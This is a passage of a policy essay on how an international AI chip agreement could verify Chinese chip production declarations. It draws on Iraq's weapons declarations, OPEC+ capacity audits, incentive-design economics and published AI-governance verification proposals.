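After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under inspection. Sanctions, including a ban on most oil sales, would remain until it complied. In its first declarations, in April 1991, Iraq admitted to some chemical weapons and missiles but concealed others, and denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme.

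That summer, as inspectors found more than Iraq's leaders had expected, Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden. It kept poor records and told the UN nothing until the following year. From then on Iraq had almost no banned weapons, but it had also destroyed much of the evidence that could have proved this.

Iraq continued its denials for another four years. In July 1995 it admitted to an offensive biological programme but said that it had never put the agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq quickly conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. This showed that the inspectors had been right to distrust Iraq, and gave them reason to doubt its new statements too.

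UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500. Iraq sent the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages that December, in which it again denied having banned weapons. The denial was essentially true. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, their search team, found no stockpiles.

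The best-known explanation comes from the Iraq Survey Group's final report, published in 2004 by its head, Charles Duelfer. It concluded that Saddam wanted above all to end the sanctions, but also to keep the ability to restart his programmes and to preserve some doubt about what he had. The doubt was aimed at Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years and suffered badly from its chemical weapons. Saddam later told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he feared America's reaction to his treatment of the inspectors. On this account, he was trying to satisfy the inspectors while deterring Iran by leaving it unsure what weapons he had.

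The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputed this in *Cheater's Dilemma*, a 2020 article based on Iraqi records and recollections. She argues that Iraq's leaders were struggling to show that they had disarmed without exposing how much they had lied, rather than trying to seem armed. Each admission could bring relief, but it could also prove an earlier declaration false, prompt new demands and make the remaining denials less believable. The leaders argued over how much to reveal and kept changing their minds.

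Saddam's control over his officials was also weaker than outsiders assumed. Scientists and security officers who had spent years hiding things kept doing so even after they were ordered to cooperate with inspectors, some because they had missed the change of policy and others because they feared punishment for whatever the inspectors might find.

The two accounts predict different behaviour. A leader who was bluffing should have hinted that he was armed, at least where Iran would hear, but Iraq flatly denied it in public for years. A regime that feared exposure should have kept cleaning up traces of weapons it no longer had, and there is good evidence that Iraq did. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell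 took this for concealment of an active programme. American military researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records concluded that such orders were meant to ensure that nothing remained for inspectors to find.

The evidence for a bluff comes largely from interviews with Saddam and his lieutenants in captivity. Saddam might have preferred to say he had outwitted Iran than to admit he had lost control of his own bureaucracy. Still, both accounts can be partly right. Fear of exposure better explains the false declarations of 1991 to 1995, because Iraq was then hiding real programmes and evidence. Concern about Iran may explain why Saddam tolerated the remaining doubt instead of doing everything possible to end it.

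Iraq was also unlikely to be rewarded for being honest about its weapons. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Inspections also put Saddam at risk, because American intelligence had used the UN teams to eavesdrop on the communications of the people who protected him.

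Misstatement brought Iraq twelve years of sanctions and led to Saddam's overthrow and death. His early lies helped him keep some documents and expertise from inspectors until 1995, but because of them, a true declaration was of no use to him by 2002.

Unless the agreement offered some amnesty for past conduct, China could face Braut-Hegghammer's dilemma in its first chip declaration. Reporting Huawei's TSMC dies honestly would amount to a confession, while a false account would have to be repeated in every later report.

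### What the cases have in common, and which cases are missing

In the fish, coal and missile cases, an outsider who knew the incentives could have predicted the direction of the error. Iraq is the exception, because its incentives conflicted and scholars still disagree about which one prevailed. Nobody could have worked out the size of the error from the incentives in any of the four cases. Readers who knew about the deception corrected too little for the coal that Chinese officials were hiding and far too much for Saddam's lies.

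More accurate figures came from people who did not depend on the goodwill of whoever reported the output, such as census staff and satellite analysts, or from evidence that no one had thought to falsify, such as the catch of a few trawlers. Chip production is harder to observe. A launch pad is visible from orbit and burning coal leaves a detectable gas in the air, but nothing outside a chip plant shows which dies it is making.

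The people who misstated the figures often benefited at first. Fisheries officials won promotions, mining districts collected taxes and Khrushchev gained a few years of prestige. Much of the harm came later and fell on others, including planners in Beijing and American taxpayers. A chip executive who expects to leave before anyone checks the figure may not be deterred by these later consequences.

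The historical record of misstated output is biased, because historians are less likely to learn of deceptions that worked. Suppose that 100 governments misstate their output and half of them succeed. If historians learn of 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will know of 45 failures and five successes, and will conclude that deception fails nine times in ten.

Some long-hidden weapons programmes became known only because a regime changed or an insider talked. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions, but they got their first detailed inside account when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and told the world in 1993, when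 the government was preparing to hand over power.

Accurate reports are also missing from the record, because few people study statistics that turned out to be right. The cases therefore can't show how often sanctioned producers lie or how often Chinese figures are wrong.

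## Reporting rules that reward accurate figures

China's fisheries officials overstated their catches because their promotion depended on growth. Economists have devised rules under which someone equally selfish would do best by reporting accurately. Each rule requires someone outside the producer's control to check a number, pay for a report or keep a promise, and any of these might be hard to arrange under a chip agreement.

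### Audits and penalties

The simplest approach is to audit reports and punish false ones. Suppose a producer gains G by lying and an audit catches the lie with probability p. A producer that is caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. On average, the lie is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × F

so honesty is at least as profitable if

F ≥ (1 − p) × G ÷ p

If a false chip figure is worth $3 billion and the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty must be at least $7 billion to remove the incentive to lie. At that penalty, a producer that lies has a 70% chance of gaining $3 billion and a 30% chance of losing $7 billion, so its expected gain is zero.

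| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the liar loses the gain | Penalty needed if the liar keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 90% | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

The last column may fit sanctions better. If Washington delays new controls for a year because of a low figure, the producer can use that year to import machines, and Washington can't take them back when it discovers the lie.

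Auditors also make mistakes, and inspectors and a chip plant could easily disagree in good faith about how many dies worked. If auditors wrongly accuse an honest producer 5% of the time, the producer risks the penalty whether it lies or not, so the penalty in the example has to rise to $8.4 billion. An honest producer would then lose an average of $420 million per report, which might be enough to keep it out of the agreement.

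No court can fine China $7 billion. The heaviest realistic penalty is probably the end of the agreement and the return of any sanctions it had lifted. If that would cost China $2 billion on top of losing what it gained by lying, inspectors would have to catch at least 60% of lies to deter it. A producer already under nearly every available sanction has even less to lose. Relaxing some controls at the start of an agreement would therefore make later threats more effective, because Washington would have something to take away.

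### Choosing which reports to check

Auditing every report is expensive. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked which ones are worth checking. In his model, only the borrower knows how much a project earned, but the lender can pay for an audit that always reveals the true amount. If audits can't be random, the best contract is an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to have earned too little to pay it.

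For example, suppose earnings are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an audit costs 5 and the lender needs to get back 30 on average. A fixed repayment of 40 is enough. The lender receives 40 in 60% of cases and an average of 20 in the rest, for an overall average of 32. Audits cost an average of 2, which leaves 30. Auditing every report would cost 5. A borrower who has earned 70 has no reason to lie, because any report above 40 leads to the same payment and any lower report leads to an audit. Townsend also noted that random audits can be cheaper still.

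A chip agreement could presume that every plant makes 1 million chips a year and send inspectors only to plants that claim to make less. This would work if the producer only wanted to understate its output. But a producer that made less and wanted to impress its funders could claim 1 million chips without being inspected. If the producer might lie in either direction, inspectors have to check high reports as well as low ones, so the rule avoids far fewer inspections.

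In Townsend's model, the lender always carries out the audits it has promised. A real inspectorate that expected honest reports might skip audits to save money, and producers would notice. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which the inspector and the producer each choose without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate $20 million and an undetected lie costs it $1 billion, while the producer still stands to gain $3 billion if its lie goes undetected or pay $7 billion if it is caught. The producer would always lie if the inspectorate never visited, but would never lie if it always visited, making the visits a waste. In equilibrium, the inspectorate visits 30% of the time, which leaves the producer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The producer lies 2% of the time, so the expected loss from skipping a visit equals the $20 million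 cost of making one.

Doubling the penalty to $14 billion would reduce visits to about 18% but leave lying at 2%, because the rate of lying depends on the inspectorate's own costs. Cheaper visits would reduce lying. A binding promise to visit at a set rate would also reduce it, as the mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966. If the inspectorate commits to visiting slightly more than 30% of the time, the producer stops lying. The visits then cost an average of about $6 million per report, compared with $20 million for visits and undetected lies without the promise.

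In a 1962 RAND Corporation study, Melvin Dresher considered an inspector with fewer visits than reporting periods. If the inspector has one visit for two periods, and catching a lie matters as much as missing one, the inspector should visit in the first period only one time in three. Saving the visit deters lying in the second period. Inspectors with a yearly allowance of surprise visits to Chinese plants would have the same reason to save some for later in the year.

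### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet factory managers traditionally earned bonuses for beating a production target, and planners based that target partly on what managers told them. Managers therefore understated what their factories could produce. In the early 1970s the government introduced a scheme meant to correct this, which Weitzman (1976) analysed in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*.

The planners propose a target, the manager reports how much the factory will make, and the bonus depends on both the report and the actual output. Suppose the target is 80. The manager earns 0.4 for each unit by which the report exceeds the target, plus 0.2 for each unit of output above the report, and loses 0.8 for each unit by which output falls short of it. If the factory can make 100:

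- A report of 90 earns 4 for exceeding the target and 2 for the extra output, a total of 6.
- A report of 100 earns 8.
- A report of 110 earns 12 but loses 8 for the shortfall, leaving 4.

A manager earns the most by reporting accurately because 0.4 lies between the other two rates. Adding one unit to the report gains the manager 0.4, but loses 0.2 if the report was too low, or 0.8 if it was already accurate. Any three rates in the same order would have this effect, so the planners don't need to know the factory's capacity or choose the rates precisely.

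Weitzman also considered managers who don't know exactly how much they will produce, which would be common at a chip plant whose yield is still changing. With these rates, the manager does best by reporting a figure that output has a one-in-three chance of falling below. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 130, the manager reports 90, although the average is 100. Increasing the middle rate from 0.4 to 0.5 would raise the report to 100.

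The scheme works only if someone reliable observes output afterwards. If the manager also controlled the final count, the best strategy would be to report 200, record 200 and collect 48. No reliable observer checks a published Huawei forecast against actual output.

The scheme also needs someone willing to pay for high reports. Soviet planners wanted more output, and Beijing could use a similar bonus to learn what SMIC could make. Washington would hardly reward SMIC for making more AI chips, but it could reverse the scheme and pay for low reports. Suppose the producer earns 0.4 for each unit its report falls below a ceiling of 120, loses 0.8 for each unit its output exceeds the report, and earns 0.2 for each unit its output falls short of the report. With true output of 100, reports of 90, 100 and 110 earn 4, 8 and 6. The accurate report again earns the most, and the producer has a reason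 to make fewer chips. But it also has a strong reason to hide some of the chips it makes, so whoever does the final count would have to find them.

### The ratchet effect

A manager who earns a good bonus this year may face a higher target next year, and so may be reluctant to reveal high capacity. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose the Soviet factory can make 100 units a year, and the planners use each year's report as the next year's target. An honest manager earns 8 in the first year and nothing in the second, because the target has risen to 100. A manager who reports 80 in the first year earns 4 for the extra output, keeps the target at 80, and earns 8 by reporting truthfully in the second year, for a two-year total of 12 instead of 8.

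Setting the target from actual output makes matters worse in a different way. A manager who reports and produces 80 in the first year earns nothing that year and 8 in the second, the same total as the honest manager for less work. The planners may then have an accurate report of output from a factory that its manager is deliberately running below capacity.

In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues tested the ratchet effect on students and factory managers in China. Some participants played firms with high or low productivity, and others played planners who set easy or tough targets after seeing the firms' output. Productive firms often revealed their high productivity at first, but with experience they learned to produce as little as unproductive ones.

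Sanctions can have the same effect as a higher target. The table shows what the original Soviet bonus is worth if each reported unit above 80 also leads to sanctions that cost the producer 0.1 or 0.3. True output is still 100.

| Report | Bonus | Bonus less sanctions of 0.1 per unit | Bonus less sanctions of 0.3 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
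| 110 | 4 | 1 | −5 |

The producer reports its output accurately if the sanctions cost it less than 0.2 per unit reported, because it gains 0.2 for each unit by which it raises a low report toward the true figure. If the sanctions cost more than that, it reports as little as it can. The cost includes every later year in which the sanctions remain, so a mild tightening that lasted ten years could outweigh a generous bonus.

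Fixing the targets in advance solves the problem if everyone believes they will stay fixed. If the target stays at 80 for both years, the honest manager earns 16, and one who reports 80 each year earns 8. Soviet planners had trouble keeping such promises, because a factory that easily beat its target was an obvious candidate for a higher one.

A chip agreement could include a use restriction, which would let governments use declared data only for the agreement and not, for example, for export-control decisions. The rule would remove the ratchet if governments obeyed it. But an American official who has read a declaration can't forget the figure when discussing the next set of controls, and China would find it difficult to prove that the official had used it.

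### One figure with a benefit and a burden

As an alternative to audit penalties, a designer can give the producer reasons both to overstate and to understate its output, and try to make them balance. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, define countervailing incentives as a case in which the agent may want to overstate or understate a value, depending on what the true value is. They trace one version to Lewis and Sappington (1989), who studied a regulated company that knows its own costs. In that model, a company with a higher cost per unit has a lower fixed cost, so overstating one means understating the other.

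Suppose the company's fixed cost falls by 10 whenever its cost per unit rises by 1, and the regulator repays whatever costs the company reports. If the company makes 15 units and overstates its cost per unit by 1, it receives 15 more for production and 10 less for fixed costs, so it gains 5. If it makes only 6 units, the same overstatement loses it 4, so it would rather understate. If it makes 10 units, it gains nothing by overstating or understating.

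Efficient companies produce more, so they are tempted to overstate their unit costs, while inefficient ones are tempted to understate them. Under Lewis and Sappington's best policy, the regulator tells companies with mid-range unit costs to produce the same amount. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to pay these companies much to be honest, but it gives up matching their production to their costs. A chip agreement with wide bands of declared output would involve a similar trade-off. Plant operators would have no reason to argue about the exact figure within a band, but the agreement would treat all plants in that band alike.

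If a rule attaches a benefit and a burden to the same number, the benefit has to be larger, or the burden smaller, for a producer whose figure is accurate. Otherwise, a plant that received $1,000 and paid $500 for every chip it declared would declare as many chips as possible. The same problem arises in Farrell and Gibbons' model when the stakes do not depend on the truth.

High-bandwidth memory could have this property, because it is useless to a plant without working dies. Suppose, with invented prices, that an agreement lets a producer import memory for every die it declares and charges a fee of $500 per declared die. Each set of memory is worth $1,000 if the producer has a die to use it with, and nothing otherwise. A producer that really has 1 million dies would face these choices:

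| Dies declared | Value of usable memory | Fee | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1,200,000 | $1,000 million | $600 million | $400 million |

The producer does best by declaring the true number, even if nobody counts the dies afterwards. Any fee between zero and $1,000 has this effect.

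This rule could fail in several ways. If the producer could resell spare memory for $600, it would declare dies it did not have. If it expected sanctions to cost it another $600 for every die it declared, the total burden would exceed the value of the memory and it would declare none. The rule would also weaken as Chinese memory makers improved, because a producer that could buy enough memory at home would not need the permits.

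The largest obstacle is political, because Washington would have to remove the memory shortage that limits Huawei's output to get an honest figure. An agreement could ration the memory permits to, say, one set for every ten declared dies. But a producer with 1 million dies would then receive only 100,000 sets for an honest report, and it would exaggerate again because it could use far more.

### Producers that can hide chips but not invent them

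Overstating a chip count is easier to expose than understating it. An inspector who doubts that a company has 1 million chips can ask to see them, but if the company reports only 600,000, the rest may be in a warehouse the inspector doesn't know about.

In *Unidirectional incentive compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) examine rules for people who can lie in only one direction. Their examples include a taxpayer who claims to be richer than the accounts show and a job applicant who claims skills that a test can check. In their main model, a supplier can exaggerate its costs but can't understate them, and they show that the opposite case works the same way.

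The designer of the rules has much more freedom when a producer has to show the chips it claims. Suppose a producer of 1 million chips could avoid $3 billion of sanctions by posing as a producer of 600,000. To make it report honestly, the agreement has to give it at least $3 billion more for the higher figure. If producers could also overstate their output, that reward might tempt the smaller producer to claim 1 million, especially if the sanctions would cost it only $2 billion. If it has to show the chips, it can't make that claim, so the agreement can safely offer even more than $3 billion.

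Even under Krähmer and Strausz's result, the large producer will report honestly only if it receives what it could have gained by hiding. They also applied their method to Lewis and Sappington's problem, where the designer always does better when only one lie is possible than when both are, because it can drop the inefficient terms that served only to deter the other lie.

The assumption is plausible for the number of finished chips but less plausible for their origin. A company could show inspectors borrowed chips, or chips with dies made by TSMC, and present them as SMIC's output. Physical checks would have to rule that out. Capacity is even easier to exaggerate, because a company can always say it would have made more if it had received the orders.

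### The OPEC+ capacity assessment

Oil producers are now trying to measure capacity for a similar purpose. OPEC+, which is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries plus Russia and other allies, sets production quotas for most of its members. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that on 30 November 2025 ministers agreed to assess each member's maximum sustainable capacity and to use the results as the basis for 2027 quotas. This capacity is the average daily output that a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance.

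Each member's quota was to be the same percentage of its assessed capacity, according to Enterprise, which cited Bloomberg. A higher capacity figure would bring a higher quota, so every member that could pump more had a reason to exaggerate its capacity. PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand* says the group turned to outside experts partly to stop members from inflating their figures.

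OPEC+ already relied on outsiders to measure output. Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova (2025), in *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan*, describe this as a legacy of old disputes over members' reported output. Capacity was harder to judge because, by late 2025, the group had produced under targets for more than five years.

#### Who audits the sanctioned members

The group planned to hire DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a petroleum consultancy in Dallas, to do the work for 19 of its then 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, which were under American sanctions, objected to an American firm. Lawler and colleagues add that the sanctions might have made the work difficult for the firm anyway.

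OPEC+ agreed to a different arrangement for Russia, Venezuela and Iran. A non-American firm, which the group's sources expected to be Indian, would assess capacity in Russia and Venezuela. Iran chose to have its capacity set from its average output from August to October 2026, as measured by the trade publications and analysts that OPEC+ normally uses. One source told Lawler and colleagues that the group had shown flexibility to reach an agreement.

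Iran's method mistakenly uses output as a measure of capacity. In a normal year, a member could raise its baseline by pumping as much as possible during those three months. But the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, almost stopped. Output can be especially misleading in such conditions. According to Interfax (2026), Iraq, also on the Gulf coast, produced 4.19 million barrels a day in February and 1.63 million in March, a fall of three-fifths that did not reflect an equal loss of capacity.

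Russia's assessment could affect the quotas more than any other. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* quoted an analyst, Jorge Leon, who put Russia's output in October 2026 at 8.4 million barrels a day against a quota of almost 10 million. An assessor who relied on recent output would recommend a large cut, while one who accepted that the shortfall was temporary might leave the quota unchanged. Russia has an interest in the second view, and a high figure would also suggest that sanctions and Ukrainian attacks had done little lasting damage. Its two main reasons for misreporting are therefore both reasons to overstate, whereas a Chinese chipmaker may have reasons to overstate and reasons to understate.

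#### The dispute and the delay

In mid-November 2026 OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, said that an independent and objective process had established members' capacities for the first time. Iraq disagreed with the result. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that the assessors had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, and that Kazakhstan also thought its figure was too low. Hürriyet Daily News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Iraq was assessed at 5 million and claimed 5.2 million.

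If quotas were 90% of capacity and oil sold for $70 a barrel, both invented figures, a difference of 300,000 barrels a day in capacity would be worth about $6.9 billion a year in permitted sales. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) reported that Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, well above the capacity it was reported to claim. This suggests that the argument is also about money for Iraq's economy and its plans to expand production, which measuring present capacity could not settle.

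Even Iraq's present output is disputed. *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push For A Bigger OPEC+ Production* (Scott, 2026) reported a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between what Baghdad says it pumps and what independent analysts measure.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Member | Planned method | Known position |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | American consultancy | Disputes a figure of 4.9 or 5 million barrels a day |
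| Kazakhstan | American consultancy | Says its figure is too low |
| Russia | Non-American firm | Produces well below its quota |
| Venezuela | Non-American firm | The United States was lifting its sanctions in the spring |
| Iran | Average output, August to October 2026 | At war during the year of assessment |

Ministers had affirmed at an earlier meeting that it was important to complete the assessment for every member, according to Alriyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. On 29 November 2026 they postponed the decision. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reported that their official reason was uncertainty in the oil market, while delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that Iraq had challenged the findings. Members that asked for more time can talk to the consultants until the end of March 2027. The group will use the capacity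 findings to set targets at its next meeting, in June 2027 or earlier.

The existing targets stay in place meanwhile. Delegates said they would last through the first quarter of 2027, and on 6 December Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that current quotas would continue into the new year for the time being, according to Sputnik's *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year* (2026). Any member that expects a lower quota, perhaps including Russia, therefore gains from a long technical dispute even if it loses the argument.

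Members can also threaten to leave. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, and the United Arab Emirates left in 2026 after years of seeking a higher one. Gulf Times reported on 30 November that Iraq was considering suspending its membership after Saudi Arabia refused to support its request. Lee (2026) reported two days later in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* that Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called its disagreement with the assessment purely technical.

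#### What the assessment lacks

The OPEC+ rules let members benefit from a high capacity figure without an equal burden. The consultants are the main safeguard against exaggeration, but they rely partly on data that members prepare. A rule closer to Weitzman's would let each member declare its own capacity and later require it to pump that amount for a test period. A member that fell short would get a smaller quota. Iraq could then keep its figure of 5.2 million barrels a day if it could produce that much. The test would have been impossible in 2026, when exports through Hormuz were blocked, and in a normal year it might flood the market.

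OPEC+ has a similar weakness. It asks members that exceed their quotas to compensate by producing less later. In the penalty formula, this removes the gain but sets F at zero, so overproduction is profitable whenever there is any chance of escaping detection or delaying the cuts. Outside measurement makes detection likely but has not produced compliance. Interfax reported that Kazakhstan exceeded its permitted level by 780,000 barrels a day in March 2026.

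Because the assessment is repeated every year, a member with an unfairly low figure can ask for a new one, but members also have an incentive to keep adding capacity. The Saudi energy minister praised the process for rewarding those who invest, which suits a group that wants to regain market share. An AI agreement that gave China a chip quota in proportion to its capacity would reward it for building more plants before each assessment. The agreement's designers could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date before negotiations began, but they would then need reliable records of past production.

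Russia, Iran and Venezuela are the closest precedents for a sanctioned chipmaker. All three rejected a firm from the country that had sanctioned them, even though that country did not belong to the organisation they were dealing with. China would have at least as much reason to refuse American inspectors at SMIC. Both sides might accept a firm from a third country. An outside body could draw the firm at random from a joint list and pay it, to avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's old auditors had. The firm's home government would also need to have no interest in selling China chipmaking tools or in stopping others from selling them.

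## Checking a declaration from Chinese chip plants

Inspectors at SMIC would find overstatement much easier to detect than understatement. Suppose a producer has made 800,000 chips but declares 1 million, with a serial number for each. If inspectors pick 20 of those numbers at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that the producer can show all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the producer had instead made 1 million chips and declared only 800,000, no sample drawn from the list would reveal the other 200,000.

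Inspectors can detect overstated capacity more easily than understated capacity. If a plant claims it can process 60,000 wafers a month, they can ask it to run at full speed and count the wafers. But a plant that falsely claims it can process only 40,000 can run slowly while they watch.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for arms control. Inspectors therefore usually start from declared sites and look separately for omissions. They can also track an input in limited supply, because the more of it the declared activities use, the less remains for hidden ones.

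### What existing proposals would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, five would protect whistleblowers, three would inspect chip plants and two would cap production. Neither of the proposals with a production cap includes plant inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Within 120 days, each country would give an international technical body a register of all its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. The body would coordinate monitoring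 of new chips from fabrication to packaging, including the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, initially just the two governments, could also limit annual production.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes plant inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and records of every transfer between firms in the supply chain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

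The most detailed account of concealment is by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, who considers three ways to make chips secretly and suggests checks for each:

- **Declared machines make more than the plant reports.** Instruments on the machines count production, and inspectors monitor the plant's purchases and everything that leaves it.
- **A declared plant contains undeclared machines.** Inspectors search the building and compare it with its plans to find secret rooms.
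- **A whole plant is undeclared.** Governments use satellites, monitor the sales of equipment suppliers and demand inspections of suspicious sites.

The nuclear record suggests that undeclared plants are the hardest violation to detect. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full international safeguards, but inspectors repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities. They eventually investigated such sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, where they had special powers after the Gulf War.

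The risk of hidden chip production is probably greatest inside known plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today because they are too large and complex. But if SMIC secretly moved 1,000 of its estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month, less than 2% of the total, from phone processors to the Ascend 910C, it could make 144,000 more of those chips a year at a 30% yield. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving a factory if they were large enough to carry a missile, but the hidden wafers would fill only 40 standard boxes a month, among 2,400 boxes of legitimate ones. Inspectors would have to know what was on the wafers as well as how many there were.

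Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that monitoring is feasible because so few companies matter, namely TSMC, ASML and three foreign memory makers. Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC and CXMT instead. The Chinese supply chain is concentrated too, but inspectors would have fewer foreign companies' records to compare with Chinese ones.

The proposals contain little discussion of why a producer might lie. Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is trying to hide something, and Baker's three routes are all forms of hiding. Scher and Thiergart do not assume that the monitored party is truthful, and their inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it claims, which would also expose exaggeration. Harack and colleagues mention in a footnote that inspections might reveal that a state was bluffing about its power. None of the 34 kinds of measure that Koopmanschap and Barten list rewards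 a government for an accurate declaration. Scher and colleagues give countries a reason to join, because members could make and own AI chips without other states acting to stop them. But a member would get this benefit even if its figures only looked accurate.

### Which check catches which lie

| Check | Overstatement | Understatement | How a producer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | Yes | No | Borrow chips or move them between sites |
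| Counting machines | Only extreme claims | No | Claim any figure below the maximum |
| Reconciling wafers, memory and packaging | Yes | Yes, if the records are independent | Falsify several companies' records or keep a secret stockpile |
| Teardowns | Only false claims of Chinese origin | No | Control which chips outsiders obtain |
| Serial-number sampling | Yes | Yes, if hidden chips share the numbering | Skip numbers or use a second series |
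| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Intimidate staff or tell very few of them |

Machine counts are a weak check because SMIC's older lithography machines have to print many layers in several passes. Suppose a plant's machines can make 50,000 passes a day and each wafer needs 50 passes. The plant can then process at most 1,000 wafers a day, or about 30,000 a month. Inspectors could reject a claim of 40,000 wafers a month but would have no reason to doubt a claim of 5,000.

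Reconciling inputs is a stronger check. Suppose the plant in the earlier example, which makes 720,000 910Cs a year from 4.8 million dies at a 30% yield, declares only 480,000 chips. It can leave its wafer records unchanged by claiming a yield of 20%, but other numbers will then be wrong:

- Memory makers will have delivered 1.92 million more stacks than the declared chips need.
- The packaging plant will have used bases for an extra 240,000 chips.
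- A 20% yield should leave 3.84 million failed dies, but the plant will have only 3.36 million. The missing 480,000 are inside the hidden chips.

The scrap matters because outsiders can't easily judge a plant's yield. Scher and colleagues propose counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and an agreement could apply the same rule to failed dies. The plant might still put 480,000 good dies in the scrap and package them later. These would make up one-eighth of the pile, so inspectors who retested 20 dies at random would have about a 7% chance of finding none of them.

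Secret stockpiles would weaken this check. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks of foreign memory left at the start of 2026, more than enough to account for the extra 1.92 million. Inspectors therefore need an accurate count of the starting stock as well as of later deliveries. Monitoring high-bandwidth memory would also miss the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use none. If Beijing told SMIC, the memory makers and the packaging plants to falsify their books together, their records might still match.

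Teardowns reveal where parts came from. If 10% of the chips that a producer calls Chinese contain foreign dies, inspectors who open 20 random chips have about a 12% chance of finding no foreign dies. If they open 40, the chance falls to 1.5%.

Whistleblowers can expose any kind of lie, and Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. An inspectorate could offer similar sums, but an engineer at SMIC who accepted one might face prosecution under Chinese secrecy law. Governments can also block contact with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, which would at least make it less obvious who had talked.

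### Estimating output from serial numbers

Suppose a producer numbers its chips in order from 1, and outsiders obtain 20 at random. The highest serial number among them is 760,000, so the producer has made at least that many chips. It has probably made more, because a sample of 20 is unlikely to include the last one. On average, the numbers in the sample are about one-twentieth of the highest number apart, so the usual estimate adds one more gap of that size:

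760,000 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 797,999, or about 798,000 chips

The true number could be somewhat higher. If the producer had made 883,000 chips, there would be a 5% chance that all 20 sampled numbers were 760,000 or lower. That makes 883,000 a reasonable upper limit, 16% above the highest number found. With a sample of 100, the limit would be only 3% above the highest number found.

This method can disprove a declaration that is too low or too high. If the producer had declared 600,000 chips, the chip numbered 760,000 would disprove that figure. If it had declared 1.5 million, the chance of finding no number above 760,000 in 20 random chips would be about one in 800,000.

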